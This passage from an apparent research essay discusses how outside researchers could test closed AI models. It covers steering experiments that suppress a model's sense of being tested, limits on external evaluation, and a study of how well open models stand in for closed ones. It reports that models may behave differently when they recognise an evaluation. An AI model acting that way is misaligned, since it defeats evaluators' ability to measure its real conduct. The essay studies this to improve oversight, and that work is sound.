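The random-vector control described earlier also matters here. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model misbehaves in 1 of 100 conversations without steering, in 3 with random vectors of the same length, and in 9 when researchers suppress its representations of being tested. Only the difference between 9 and 3 is evidence about those representations in particular. Even that difference wouldn't give the rate of misbehaviour in real use, since the vectors may also suppress other things, such as a general suspicion of strange requests.

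An outside researcher with only chat access can't run this experiment. They can make the test more realistic or tell the model that it isn't a test, but both approaches change the model's input, and the model may still respond as if it were being tested. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists models' awareness of being evaluated as one of three reasons why testing a finished model from outside isn't enough. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute also had less than a week each to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues.

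Yet for this experiment, the researcher only needs to make a vector from contrasting prompts, subtract it at chosen layers throughout generation, and repeat the test with random vectors. Handles to stored activations would be enough if the server could average and subtract them and draw the random vectors itself. A feature list would be enough only if it included the right feature, and the developer whose tests are in question would choose what goes on the list.

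### Open models as substitutes

Outsiders can also study an open model and hope that the results apply to a closed one. In June 2026, Chlenski and colleagues tested how well this works, using eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. They couldn't write to activations in the closed models, so they compared how the models responded to changes in the text. Each model answered yes-or-no questions about a passage. They then removed one sentence at a time and measured how much the model's preference between the two answers changed.

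They report agreement as r², the share of the variation in one model's results that can be predicted from the other model's results with a straight line. An r² of 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means none.

| What they compared | Two open models | An open and a closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Preference between yes and no | 0.650 | 0.669 |
| Effect of removing a sentence | 0.399 | 0.404 |

These are medians over pairs of models. For the effect of removing a sentence, the share of variation explained ranged from 0.031 to 0.555 across pairs of an open and a closed model, so even the best open substitute left almost half of the variation unexplained.

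Much of the agreement between Llama 3-8B's and GPT-4o's answers came from both models getting the same questions right. Their r² was 0.66 over all questions but only 0.42 and 0.35 within the two groups of questions that share a correct answer. Within these groups, the gap between the two rows of the table was narrower, and it reversed for questions that both models answered correctly. The low agreement about the effects of sentences is therefore a better reason for caution than the gap between the rows.

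Similar internals didn't guarantee that the same sentences affected the models' answers either. Open models attended to much the same sentences (median r² of 0.904 for average attention), but one open model's attention barely predicted which removals would affect another model's answer (median 0.005). When removing a sentence changed the final activations, the size of the change agreed well between models (0.843), but how far it pointed towards one answer or the other, which is what matters for steering and patching, did not (0.201).

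The study didn't edit any activations, so it doesn't show directly whether a patching result transfers from one model to another. Two models could respond differently to a missing sentence and still use the same kind of mechanism to look up a fact. The study also covered only questions with a few fixed answers, and its closed models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, are well behind the current ones. But if the sentence that matters often differs between models, it seems risky to assume that the layer or head that matters is the same.

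Closely related models agreed much better, with an r² of 0.826 between Llama 3.1-70B and Llama 3.3-70B for the effect of removing sentences. A developer who won't allow writes to its main model could therefore help by releasing a close relative, such as an earlier version, and publishing how well the two agree on tests like this one. This would still be a substantial concession, because the relative would reveal much of the main model's design.

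Researchers can run the same check before relying on a substitute if the closed model returns log-probabilities. According to Chlenski and colleagues, the Claude and GPT-5 families don't. Researchers can instead ask the same question many times and count the answers. With 1,000 samples and a true probability of 50%, the estimate has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, which is small enough to detect the sentences with large effects. Sampling works badly when the model almost always gives the same answer, because a sentence can then change the odds of that answer a lot without changing the count.
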